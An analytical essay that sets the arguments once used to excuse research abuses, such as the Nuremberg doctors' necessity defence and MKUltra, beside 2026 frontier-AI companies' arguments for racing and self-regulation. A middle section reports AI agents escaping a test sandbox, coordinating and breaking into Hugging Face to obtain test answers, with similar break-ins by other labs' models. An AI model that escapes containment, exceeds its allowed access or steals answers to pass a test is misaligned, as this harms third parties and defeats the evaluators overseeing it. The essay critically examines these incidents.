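# Arguments once used to excuse research abuses, compared with arguments for racing and limited outside review in frontier AI

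## The experiments, the reforms that followed and the AI companies of 2026

In the mid-twentieth century, doctors, scientists and officials in several countries carried out harmful experiments on people who had not agreed or were in no position to refuse. They argued that the war demanded the research, that the enemy would not wait, that the subjects were going to die or fall ill anyway, that only doctors could judge medical work, and that telling the public would do harm. Judges, journalists and government commissions later checked these arguments against the records, and most of the rules that now protect people in medical research came out of those investigations.

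The companies that build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) use similar arguments to explain why they must move fast or why outsiders should have limited power over them. In July 2026 more than 1,200 AI company employees signed a petition for slower development. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, one of them, the OpenAI research scientist Alex Zhao, compared the AI race with the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the atomic bomb, and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks.

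The resemblance between these arguments proves little by itself. An argument once used to excuse abuse can be sound when someone else makes it, and training a language model is very different from infecting a prisoner with malaria. The history is useful because people eventually checked the premises of the earlier arguments.

### Justification and rationalization

A justification is a reason that, if its premises are true, makes an act right or permissible. A rationalization is a reason someone gives for an act that they chose on other grounds and do not give up when the reason's premises turn out to be false.

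Suppose a man drives home at twice the speed limit because, he says, his daughter is ill. If she is, and ten minutes matter, he may be justified. Then his wife phones to say the girl is fine. If he slows down, the illness was his reason. If he keeps speeding and says the road is empty anyway, the illness was never his reason, and the empty road probably isn't either.

The daughter may also really be ill while the man speeds because he enjoys it. His reason is then sound, but it isn't why he acts. So we need evidence about the world to judge whether the premises hold, and separate evidence about the speaker's conduct, especially after a premise has failed, to judge whether the speaker depends on them. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, grants that plausible arguments supported both joining the Manhattan Project and using the bomb on Japan. He therefore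 looks for principles that would help a person tell a world where racing is the best path from one where it is "hubristic self-delusion".

### The experiments and the rules

Doctors in the Nazi concentration camps experimented on prisoners to answer the German military's questions. They froze people to learn how to revive airmen who had come down in the North Sea, and gave others only seawater to drink. According to MIT Technology Review's *The Dilemmas of Experimenting on People* (1997), the doctors rationalized this partly on the grounds that most of the prisoners were due to die anyway. The urgency of the war, the approval of the highest state authorities and ordinary academic ambition to be first also encouraged them.

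From the mid-1940s, University of Chicago researchers working with the US Army infected prisoners at the Stateville penitentiary in Illinois with malaria to test drugs for troops in the Pacific. The prisoners had signed consent forms, but they may not have been able to consent freely while in prison.

Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working for the Manhattan Project and its successor injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium, almost all without their knowledge. The doctors wanted to know how much plutonium the body retains so they could set exposure limits for workers.

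MKUltra, a Central Intelligence Agency program begun in 1953, studied drugs and other means of controlling behavior. Its staff and contractors gave people LSD without their knowledge. In 1973 the agency's director ordered the program's files destroyed.

From 1956 until the early 1970s, a team led by the pediatrician Saul Krugman deliberately infected children with hepatitis at the Willowbrook State School, a Staten Island institution for children with intellectual disabilities. Parents had signed permission forms. Krugman defended the experiments by arguing that the disease was so common there that the children would catch it anyway.

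The main reforms came in this order:

- 1947, Nuremberg Code: after the trial of 23 Nazi doctors and medical scientists, the judges set out ten conditions for permissible experiments on people, beginning with voluntary consent.
- 1964, Declaration of Helsinki: the World Medical Association wrote a code of its own, which let doctors skip consent for experimental treatment of their patients if asking was not "consistent with patient psychology".
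- 1966, US Public Health Service policy: the surgeon general told institutions that took the service's grants to have a committee review research on people, and told researchers to obtain consent.
- 1974, National Research Act: Congress wrote review by such committees, now known as institutional review boards (IRBs), into law and set up a national commission on research ethics.
- 1979, Belmont Report: the commission published the principles behind the rules, which are respect for persons, beneficence and justice.
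- 1991, Common Rule: federal agencies adopted shared regulations for the research on people that they conduct or fund.

The first and last entries are forty-four years apart, and both MKUltra and Willowbrook began after the first. The Nuremberg judges had plainly rejected national security as an excuse, but their Code had no legal force and nobody to enforce it, and most doctors thought it had nothing to do with them. Jay Katz, a Yale psychiatrist and law professor quoted in MIT Technology Review, described their attitude: "It was a good ethics code for barbarians."

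American law changed because abuses were exposed. In 1966 the Harvard anesthesiologist Henry Beecher published a list of 22 abuses from the recent medical literature. In 1972 a journalist revealed the Tuskegee study, in which Public Health Service doctors had followed about 400 black men with syphilis since the 1930s without telling them they had it or treating them, even after penicillin became available. The same service had required committee review of the scientists it funded since 1966.

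### The developers in 2026

The developers, meaning the companies that train frontier models, include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini; Meta; and Elon Musk's xAI. Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, raising $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

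The developers themselves say that AI could do enormous damage. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), names loss of control over AI systems, their misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption. Amodei left OpenAI because he thought it did not take the dangers seriously enough, and then co-founded Anthropic, which calls its existence a calculated bet. In a passage that Lawfare quotes, Anthropic reasons that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the front than to leave that place to others. OpenAI's leaders write in *People must remain in control of the future*, from November 2026, that AI should empower people and leave them in control. They give this as their reason both for continuing to build AI and for wanting limits on how capable it becomes relative to people.

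### The Hugging Face break-in

One of these dangers became real in July 2026. OpenAI (2026) reported on July 21 that it had been testing how well its models could break into computer systems. It had reduced their usual refusals and put them in an environment without direct internet access. The AI agents (models that act by themselves over many steps) escaped that environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the solutions to the test they were taking. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and disclosed it the week before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

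OpenAI stopped using the most capable of the models involved and accepted slower research in exchange for stricter controls. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced a pause in training, Axios reported. On August 26 the company published a 37-page technical report. Based on that report, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) states that OpenAI had missed, and failed to act on, several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of test environments. Because the admission comes from the company's own account, it is stronger evidence than a critic's accusation would be.

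OpenAI also asked two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, for an outside assessment, and they published 91 pages. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had asked them to look only at the events of July 7 to 13, which excluded the weeks of warning signs. METR estimated that during that week about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep separate, found a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026) reports the investigators' caveats that the logs were huge and did not capture all the activity, and that other AI agents helped to read them.

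Other developers then found cases of their own, which KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists by date. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and said on July 30 that Claude had broken into three organizations. Meta reported a similar case on August 5. On September 18, after *The Wall Street Journal* had asked, Google disclosed that Gemini had got into three companies in May.

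How alarming all this is remains in dispute. Amodei concedes that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, but he worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm with the same faults and more ability could take over much of the internet. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face and so speaks for the victim, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at close to zero. Neither man measured anything. As Exame points out, a record of containment failures does not yield a rate for some future disaster, and Delangue's figure is a personal estimate. (Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI runs on, had by then agreed to buy his company for $12.93 billion.)

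### The calls for pacing

Pacing means deliberately slowing gains in AI capability, without stopping them, so that safety work can keep up. The signatories of the July petition asked Washington to back an international framework for it and wrote that no company could slow down alone under "intense competitive pressure". On September 12 Amodei also called for pacing. His two reasons were the break-in and recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more capable AI systems with less and less human work, which he said was starting to happen across the industry. METR later reviewed internal data from his company, Anthropic, and interviewed its staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the change to help from AI, as WPXI reported.

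Amodei proposed three steps: embedded evaluators (outside assessors with access close to an employee's), then coordination among companies in democratic countries, then coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. Anthropic immediately committed to the first. Amodei wrote that he had not wanted a slowdown in 2023 because the models were too weak to learn much from, so there was nothing useful to do with the extra time. He now thinks the time could be used well, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

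Altman agreed within hours, and on September 29 the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves. On November 30 Amodei published a second essay and OpenAI published its statement on limits. Amodei outlined principles for a law and announced two measures at Anthropic, which Lotz (2026) describes in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The company would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to research better ones, and it had put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Two days later VandeHei and Allen (2026) wrote in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that eleven weeks of such appeals had produced no new laws and no real enforcement in Washington.

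### One sentence from November

The most compact statement of Anthropic's case for continuing AI development is one sentence in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", that AI has great benefits, and that he believes it can be built safely. He adds in parentheses that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

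The two adjectives mean different things. "Infeasible" means that a halt cannot happen whatever anyone wants, which is the argument from inevitability. None of the three reasons does much to support that, because a halt can be possible even if stopping is dangerous and continuing is profitable. The support comes from an interview in June, when Amodei said that every relevant player, including geopolitical adversaries, would have to agree to a pause and that it would have to be verifiable. He did not expect China to act responsibly, but he also said that "we should be willing to at least try", according to 6abc's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei calls for stronger regulation of AI*. His company had just called for a mechanism through which developers and governments could slow or temporarily pause together, as Quartz (2026) reported. So "infeasible" is a forecast about whether governments will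 agree, which Anthropic is trying to influence, and it does not show that continued development is inevitable.

The reasons do bear on whether a pause is "undesirable". The point about authoritarian states is the rivalry argument, which counts against a pause that binds American companies while China continues, but not against one that binds everybody. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, asked Amodei to say outright whether he would want an indefinite pause if all the relevant parties joined it; the sentence leaves that open. The point about benefits is a mild form of the necessity argument. It counts heavily against never building AI but much less against building it two years later, which is roughly the trade that Amodei had recommended in September.

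The belief that AI can be built safely is the most important of the three reasons, because the other two depend on it. If nobody can build AI safely, there is no advantage in building it before an authoritarian state does, and the benefits may never arrive. Amodei seems to accept this, since his promise to stop is tied only to the belief in safety. Taken at his word, he would not let rivalry or the prospect of cures keep Anthropic going if he lost confidence in safety. Because this reason includes a condition for withdrawing it, it has the form of a justification.

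The condition is weak, though. It depends on what Anthropic believes, and the sentence specifies no test result, threshold or outsider whose finding would count. thezvi found no explanation of why Amodei thinks Anthropic can build AI safely, or why he thinks the company would notice and stop if it could not. It is also unclear who "we" are. VandeHei and Allen cite reporting that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released, and that some want to stop training new ones. Believing a model is unsafe to release is different from believing safe AI is impossible, so the condition has not obviously been met, but some of the people included in "we" have moved a good part of the way toward meeting it.

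Anthropic deserves some credit for its six-week delay, which nobody forced and no incident prompted. Amodei says that the delay will last longer if he is not satisfied by January, and he calls six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The company's shares rose 15.9% on the day he announced the delay, so it did not hurt the share price. OpenAI has made a similar promise, to forgo superintelligence rather than surrender human control, and says that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Each company alone decided when to slow down and will decide when it has done so for long enough, which brings in a fourth argument, that the experts are the right people to judge their own work.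 Amodei's sentence does not include the fifth argument, secrecy, but Delangue raised the subject in July, when he said that no single company "working in secret" would solve AI safety.

In one line each, the five arguments are:

- Necessity: the work will do so much good, or prevent so much harm, that its costs are worth bearing.
- Rivalry: if we hold back, someone worse will get there first.
- Inevitability: it will happen whatever we do, so our holding back would change nothing.
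- Expert self-governance: only the people who do the work understand it well enough to judge it.
- Secrecy: letting outsiders see the work would itself cause harm.

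## The argument that the work is necessary

Anyone who pleads necessity admits that an act does harm, or may do, and claims that the harm is worth it. The plea needs four premises:

- Goal: the act serves something important enough to excuse serious harm.
- Means: nothing less harmful would achieve it.
- Proportion: the harm is no greater than the goal warrants.
- Authority: whoever decides has the right to impose the harm on the people who bear it.

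All four premises have to hold. Suppose a surgeon amputates a crushed leg to save a man's life. If antibiotics would have saved him, the means premise is false. If the man was awake and competent and refused, the authority premise is false, and his survival doesn't make it true.

### The defence at Nuremberg

Karl Brandt, Hitler's personal doctor, was the supreme medical authority in Germany by the end of the war. On 14 July 1947 his lawyer, Servatius, began *Final Plea for Defendant Karl Brandt* by denying that the tribunal had any power over what a state did inside its own borders (the Nuremberg Trials Project at Harvard Law School Library has put the transcript online). He then rested the case on the "hard necessity of the State". He argued that soldiers had to be kept alive, and that women and children would have had no protection against the gas attack Germany expected unless it found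 45 million gas masks. He said the experiments with phosgene gas had killed four prisoners who were under sentence of death, but weighed against these deaths a tablet that he said would protect everybody. He also asked what the airman over Hiroshima had thought, and answered that the Americans too had sacrificed hundreds of thousands to save their own soldiers.

Servatius said that the political leader, not the physician, had the right to decide. Another defence plea, from 17 July in the Nuremberg Trials Project transcript, put the same idea as a legal rule that if the state recognizes and promotes a scientific purpose, the means necessary to it are lawful. Lawyers for Siegfried Ruff, who had helped run high-altitude experiments at Dachau, told the court that day that the experiments were "absolutely necessary for Germany at war" and had gone no further than the problem required, according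 to the Nuremberg Trials Project. The defence therefore covered all four premises.

Gerhard Rose, the air force's consultant on hygiene and tropical medicine, had the strongest factual basis for this argument, because typhus was a real threat. The Nuremberg Trials Project records that his lawyer cited an estimate of 25 to 30 million cases and 2.5 to 3 million deaths between 1918 and 1921. In surviving fragments of the plea, also held by the project, the lawyer argued that typhus again endangered millions of people in Germany and the occupied east in 1943, that a right of self-preservation applied, and that tens of thousands had survived as a result.

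Doctors at the Buchenwald camp vaccinated prisoners and then infected them with typhus. Rose, who knew the science, testified that the experiments had shown that the useful vaccines did not prevent infection but almost certainly prevented death. He said they had also shown that vaccines grown in eggs, in rabbit lungs and in lice worked equally well, which opened the way to mass production, and that several others were useless. He asserted the means premise when he said, "We learned this only through the Buchenwald experiments." His testimony is in Mazal Library's *Nuernberg Military Tribunal, Volume II*, an online copy of the printed trial record.

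The defence lawyers also cited American experiments. *The Nuremberg Doctors' Trial* (Aurey, 2017) lists these, including the malaria research at Stateville. In June 1945, *Life* magazine had reported on 800 men taking part in the malaria work in three American prisons, presenting them as enemies of society who were helping science fight another enemy. The prosecution's expert, the physician Andrew Ivy, testified that more prisoners volunteered for such research than the researchers could use. Servatius called this "purchased voluntariness", saying that prisoners sign because they want money, cigarettes or a shorter sentence.

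He had a point, and Aurey thinks the prosecution struggled to answer it. But the comparison helps Brandt less than it seems to. Whether or not the Stateville men chose freely, the men at Buchenwald had no choice. Both armies also had soldiers falling ill, so both could plead wartime need with equal sincerity. If Stateville was any better than Buchenwald, it must be for some reason other than necessity.

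### How the judges answered

According to Aurey, the prosecution accepted that each defendant had seen some necessity in what he did, but replied that a trial that admitted the necessity of the state as a defence would have no meaning. Another Nuremberg tribunal, which tried the industrialist Alfried Krupp, gave a fuller reason. It reasoned that the laws of war exist for emergencies, and that a country has no laws of war at all if it may drop them whenever it judges its own position to be critical. The problem there is the authority premise, because the state that wanted the exception was also the only judge of whether it needed one.

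According to the Nuremberg Trials Project's *Transcript for NMT 1*, the judges in the doctors' case found that many of the experimenters were unqualified, that many experiments took place "at random for no adequate scientific reason", and that every one involved unnecessary suffering. None of the subjects in the record had consented. The defendants' claim of necessity therefore failed for much of the work, since an experiment without a scientific reason can't be necessary.

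Rose's case is worse than his testimony suggests. In November 1943 the SS sent 100 prisoners to the Natzweiler camp for a colleague's vaccine research. According to the judgment in Mazal Library's volume, eighteen died on the journey, and the colleague found the rest too ill to use and asked for healthier ones. A month later Rose wrote to ask the colleague to obtain extra people so that he could test a Danish vaccine alongside the other vaccines. The judges accepted that Rose may have objected at first, but found that he had overcome his scruples and knowingly taken an active part.

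The judges did not dispute Rose's results. His defence was that a state may order experiments on condemned prisoners whether they agree or not. The judges wrote that this "entirely misses the point of the dominant issue". Whatever a state might do to its own citizens, international law did not let it do this to the people of a country it occupied, according to the Mazal Library. Rose got life imprisonment, later reduced. Scientists went on arguing about whether data from the camps were any good, but the verdict did not depend on the answer. Aurey cites a 1984 count of at least 45 scientific articles that had used the data, and also researchers who reject them outright.

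Unlike that ruling, which covered foreigners under occupation, the Nuremberg Code covers everybody, and its second principle addresses necessity. The judges had noted that defenders of human experimentation justify it by results "unprocurable by other methods or means of study". A few lines later, they used the same phrase in the Code to require that an experiment should yield fruitful results for the good of society that other methods could not, and should not be "random and unnecessary in nature".

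Brandt's lawyer invoked necessity after the experiments, to lift a prohibition. Under the Code, necessity is instead a condition for starting an experiment, and meeting it doesn't excuse a researcher from the other nine principles. He must also have the subject's voluntary consent (the first), keep the risk within what the humanitarian importance of the problem justifies (the sixth) and be ready to stop (the tenth). The Code does not say who has to prove that other methods would fail. But if an experiment is impermissible unless they would, any doubt counts against going ahead, and the burden of proof falls on the person who wants to run it.

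The Code's first principle also gives the decision to the research subject, whereas Servatius gave it to the political leader. Aurey complains that this was a little unrealistic, because researchers found their subjects in prisons, barracks and poor neighbourhoods, where people had little free choice. The complaint is fair, but it is a reason to apply the principle more strictly.

### The cost of delay

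The AI argument starts with people who are already dying. Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and he has a personal reason to hurry, because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right about the cures, people will die because of delay, and their deaths matter just as much even though nobody can name them in advance.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who helped bring the risks of superintelligent AI to public attention, makes a careful version of this argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares developing AI to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive is on course to die within decades, so in his view there is no safe option.

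His simplest model has one decision, to launch superintelligence now or never. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Let x be the probability that the launch kills everybody. Launching raises life expectancy if

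(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. On these assumptions a person who wants to live as long as possible should accept a 90% chance of human extinction.

Most of that result comes from the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, at the same quality as now, the same formula would put the limit at 33%. Bostrom includes that case and adds a preference for earlier benefits and an aversion to gambling with one's life, both of which lower the risk a person should accept in many cases. He then drops the assumption that superintelligence must be built now or never, and lets safety research reduce x during a delay. In most cases, he finds that the best delay is between zero and a few years.

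Bostrom's model overstates how many people would die during a delay. It spreads deaths evenly over the 40 years, so that 2.5% of people die in each year of waiting. But 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, which is less than 0.8% of the world's population. The two figures differ because most deaths come in old age. Suppose a launch today carried a 20% risk of killing everyone. At Bostrom's rate, waiting a year saves lives on balance if it brings the risk below about 18%. At the real rate, the risk only has to fall below about 19.5%. If Amodei is even roughly right about how much safer an extra year or two would make us, waiting would save more lives than launching now.

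Bostrom might not object. For many cases he advises "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. He also warns against reading too much into the model, which he says does not by itself imply any policy. In a preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he advises readers not to fixate on the numbers. Not all readers have heeded these warnings. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, summarized the paper in his newsletter, *Import AI 445*, under the heading "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it". A commenter on the forum LessWrong blamed the paper itself for stating conclusions flatly when they depend on unusual assumptions. Someone replied by asking whether the assumptions could be any more prominent than in the title, which includes the words "for Existing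 People".

Bostrom's decision to count only people alive now matters most for the proportion premise. Extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing, and he acknowledges having shown in 2003 that, if those generations count, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they reduce the risk. He leaves that analysis for future work. A reader who cares at all about whether humanity continues can't take the 97% as a limit on acceptable risk.

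The goal premise is strong, since nobody disputes that curing disease is vital. The means premise is weaker. At Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day, Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model would mean about 7 million deaths. That total is right only if the next model lies on the only route to the cures and every later step slips by the full six weeks. But researchers can keep using today's models in medicine during the delay. Bostrom himself doubts that AI systems just short of full capability would cut death rates quickly, because new treatments must go through long clinical trials and then reach the whole world. If promising drugs are already waiting for trials, adding another six weeks later may make no difference to anyone. He also accepts that anti-aging medicine from another source, including more specialized AI, could make the best launch date considerably later.

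The surgery comparison fails on the authority premise. A heart patient hears the odds and decides whether to have the operation. In Bostrom's version the patient is the whole of humanity, which nobody has asked, and its members would not all make the same choice. His own chapter on distribution shows this: the old, the sick and the poor gain from an early launch, while the young and healthy do better to wait. Some people who stand to gain also object. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, is 58 and so closer to the old group than the young one, but in *full speed ahead* he calls the accelerationism he finds in the paper "abhorrent". Bostrom has shown at most that an operation might be in the patient's interest, and a surgeon would still need the patient's consent.

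### A careful company at the frontier

A second version of the argument is that it matters who builds AI. In his November essay, Amodei argues that how dangerous AI turns out to be depends on how people train it, test it and hold it back, and he rejects the picture of AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. On this view, a careful company at the front can reduce the risk from everybody's models by publishing its safety techniques for others to use and by making good practice a way to attract staff. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and that once a few have done so, the other companies nearly always become more interested in that practice.

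This mechanism is believable, and one good example supports it. When Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in September, OpenAI promised to do the same. The only other evidence is Amodei's impression of how competitors react. He doesn't count how many practices spread and how many didn't.

Amodei writes that being the leader makes Anthropic's example more powerful, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". The company that exists to make the race safer therefore also makes it faster, and the proportion premise depends on which effect is larger. Amodei believes that Anthropic's record vindicates the strategy overall, but confirming this would require a comparison with a world without Anthropic, which nobody can observe.

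He points out a gap in the means premise in a footnote, where he says that setting an example still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in the lead. A company could therefore stay a step behind, accelerate the field less and keep part of the benefit. Whether that is better depends on how fast influence falls with distance from the front, which he does not estimate. If the worry is that someone worse would then take the lead, the argument has become one about rivals. As for authority, Anthropic appointed itself and judges its own carefulness. Claude's break-ins at three organizations show that careful companies make the same kinds of mistakes as others.

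### Safety research on frontier models

The developers' strongest argument is that safety research needs advanced models to study. When people proposed a pause in 2023, Amodei thought it "made little sense". The models of that time could not act coherently in the world, and they weren't capable of much deception or of serious cyberattacks. Slowing down to study their dangers would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models can do these things, so time gained by slowing down would now be well spent.

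Part of this argument is hard to deny. No one could have watched a 2023 model do what the agents did together in the Hugging Face break-in. Bostrom's model includes a similar idea, a "safety windfall" once the real system exists, with very fast progress for some weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and then a long slowdown. These are assumptions, not measurements, but they follow from the ordinary engineering fact that it's easier to find a machine's faults when you have the machine.

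Amodei's claim about 2023 is weaker than his claim about 2026, because extra time can be used for more than experiments on models. People can also write laws, train inspectors and build secure test environments. OpenAI missed several warnings before the July break-in, and a company can learn to act on warnings without a frontier model. Amodei now says that pacing would leave more time for public deliberation, which he calls surely a good thing, and that would have been true in 2023 as well.

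The argument for putting off caution until the models are powerful enough to be dangerous is also somewhat convenient, since a developer could have used it in any year up to this one. But Amodei stopped using it and called for pacing when the models changed. He resembles the speeding driver in the example, who slows down after the phone call, although Amodei slowed down only a little, and after a frightening summer.

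The means premise, applied to safety research, is the one developers have supported best, but it covers less than they sometimes need it to. It shows that researchers need models about as capable as the ones that cause the problems, and those models already exist. A developer who wants to train a stronger model for the sake of safety has to show that researchers have little left to learn from current models, but Amodei calls these "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

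The other premises are shakier here than the means premise. The small harm so far gives some support to the proportion premise, but Amodei's forecast of what a more capable swarm could do counts heavily against it. The authority premise is shaky because Hugging Face never agreed to take part in OpenAI's test, and its staff learned they were part of it only when they caught the intruder.

### Speed and review

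None of the three versions gives a reason for any particular speed. A person can believe that the world needs AI and also that it should arrive two years later, as Amodei does. He says that failing to build it would deprive humanity of its benefits, and that building it too fast is "reckless". To justify the current pace, a developer has to show that a specific delay would lose more in benefits than it would remove in risk. Bostrom attempts this calculation with assumptions that favour hurry, and the result often favours a short pause. A developer who defends the current pace by describing the diseases AI will cure has not made this comparison.

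The need for AI is an even weaker reason to avoid outside review. Whether some work is necessary is a question of fact that an outsider can examine. A reviewer can check whether there is another method, how large the risk is, and whether the company has stopped when it said it would. An honest developer with good answers has much to gain from a reviewer who confirms them. Review takes time, and a badly designed rule can add paperwork without removing any danger, which is one of the drawbacks Bostrom lists. That is an objection to bad review, and a developer who raises it should be able to say what good review would look like, as Amodei has done with embedded evaluators.

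In one version of Bostrom's model, nobody knows how dangerous the new system is, and its builders test it repeatedly as they make it safer. The tests can distinguish a terrible system from one that isn't obviously terrible, but they can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk of catastrophe from a 20% one. Testing still improves the expected outcome, because the builders launch sooner when the system keeps passing and wait longer when it keeps failing. Bostrom adds that this gain depends on whether the people in charge are "willing and able" to let the results change their decision.

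## The argument that a rival will get there first

The argument from rivalry, unlike the argument from inevitability, assumes that holding back would change the outcome. A speaker can combine the two by saying that someone else will build the thing anyway and that it had better be us, but the second half of that sentence still needs facts about the rival. It has five premises:

- Intent: the rival is trying to get the thing.
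- Ability: the rival could get it first.
- Stakes: the rival's winning would be worse than our winning, by more than the harm we cause by hurrying.
- Effect: our going faster changes who wins.
- No agreement: the two sides can't arrange for both to hold back.

A farmer who drains a shared well at night because he thinks his neighbor is doing the same depends on all five. If he is wrong about the neighbor, he has wasted the water and given the neighbor, who can see the level dropping, a good reason to start pumping.

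### What the CIA feared

MKUltra is a good historical test of this argument because its founders justified it largely by what the Soviet Union and China might be doing. Much of the public evidence is in the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Project MKULTRA, the CIA's Program of Research in Behavioral Modification* (1977), the printed record of a hearing that August. The volume also reprints a chapter by the Church Committee, the Senate inquiry that investigated the intelligence agencies in 1975.

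Alarm about Communist methods began before MKUltra. In 1947 the US Navy started testing possible truth drugs after hearing that the Soviets had achieved "amazing results" with them. In 1950 the CIA set up its own project, Bluebird, partly to protect its staff from enemy interrogators. In 1952 the chief of the CIA's medical staff wrote that there was ample evidence that the Communists were using drugs, electric shock and possibly hypnosis. He found it hard not to become "rabid about our apparent laxity". He wanted the agency to develop such techniques more aggressively, but under strict control because of the havoc they could cause "in unscrupulous hands".

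LSD frightened the CIA most. The agency had received reports that the Soviet Union was working hard to produce the drug and had tried to buy the world's supply. A CIA officer testified in 1975 that he and his colleagues were "literally terrified", because LSD was the one material they had found that seemed to have fantastic possibilities if used wrongly. His fear sounds sincere, but it doesn't show that the reports were true, and the Church Committee describes the attempted purchase only as something the CIA had heard.

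In April 1953 Richard Helms, then a senior official in the CIA's covert operations branch, proposed MKUltra to the agency's director, who approved it ten days later. Helms wrote that the research would support clandestine operations and show what an enemy could do in theory, so that the United States could defend itself against a foe who "might not be as restrained in the use of these techniques as we are". By this point the premise about the rival's intent had become very weak, since Helms's argument required only that the Soviets might be close to having a mind-control drug.

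The Church Committee found that defense "soon became secondary". In 1952 the CIA moved Bluebird's successor, Artichoke, from the office that studied enemy science to the security office, which would use the techniques. One memorandum described the aim as getting information out of people "whether willing or not". Fear of a Soviet drug is a reason to learn how to detect it and treat its victims, but a much weaker reason to stockpile one's own. Helms argued that developing a weapon teaches you how to defend against it. He was partly right, but the agency could have learned a good deal of that from volunteers.

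### What MKUltra did to people

Stansfield Turner, who ran the CIA in 1977, told the senators that the surviving files covered 149 subprojects and named 185 outside researchers and 80 institutions, including 44 colleges or universities and 3 prisons. Most of these researchers and institutions did not know that the CIA was paying. Six of the subprojects definitely involved tests on people who did not know they were taking part, and others may have.

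Inmates at a federal prison for drug offenders in Lexington, Kentucky, volunteered to take hallucinogens. They signed a general consent form after a brief physical examination, and the researchers rewarded them with the drug they were addicted to.

In the last stage of the LSD testing, officers of the Bureau of Narcotics, acting for the CIA, secretly gave the drug to people who had not volunteered, in ordinary settings that included apartments the agency used in New York and San Francisco. The CIA reasoned that tests under accepted scientific procedures did not show everything that might happen in a real operation. It wanted results from people "at all social levels, high and low, native American and foreign".

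These tests could hardly have helped the United States keep up with any rival. Senator Edward Kennedy said at the hearing that the agents who watched the subjects were not qualified scientific observers and could seldom reach a subject after the first few hours. Some people were ill for days without effective follow-up. The agency itself had conceded that the tests made little scientific sense. So the effect premise fails here even if the Soviet threat was as bad as the CIA feared.

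The best-documented victim was Frank Olson, an Army expert on biological agents. On November 19, 1953, Sidney Gottlieb, the chemist who ran MKUltra, and his colleague Robert Lashbrook experimented on guests at a meeting of CIA and Army scientists in Maryland. Lashbrook put LSD into a bottle of Cointreau, and Gottlieb told the guests about it some twenty minutes after they had finished their drinks. Olson became deeply depressed over the following days. Lashbrook took him to a New York doctor who had experience with LSD and clearance from the CIA, but who was an allergist with no degree in psychiatry. Early on November 28, Olson fell to his death from a tenth-floor hotel window. The CIA made sure that his family received death benefits but did not tell them about the drug.

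Gottlieb later testified that he had thought LSD fairly harmless. The Church Committee pointed to a memorandum that his staff had received from Henry Beecher, who would expose research abuses in 1966. Beecher described a doctor in Geneva, prone to depression, who took LSD in an experiment and killed herself three weeks later. Gottlieb said he did not remember reading the memorandum. The CIA's general counsel complained at the time of "a very casual attitude" among Gottlieb's colleagues, who had remarked that a death was one of the risks of scientific experimentation.

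The CIA and the Army had also come to treat each other as rivals, and the secrets they kept from each other put people in more danger. The Army hid its overseas LSD tests, and the CIA secretly tried to find out about them. One of the Army's field projects went ahead partly because the Army had concluded that LSD never caused lasting harm. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence record, the CIA's failure to report a death may well have led the Army to start an unnecessary and potentially lethal program. In projects Third Chance and Derby Hat, Army interrogators questioned 16 people who had not volunteered and did not know they had been given LSD.

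### How well the fear held up

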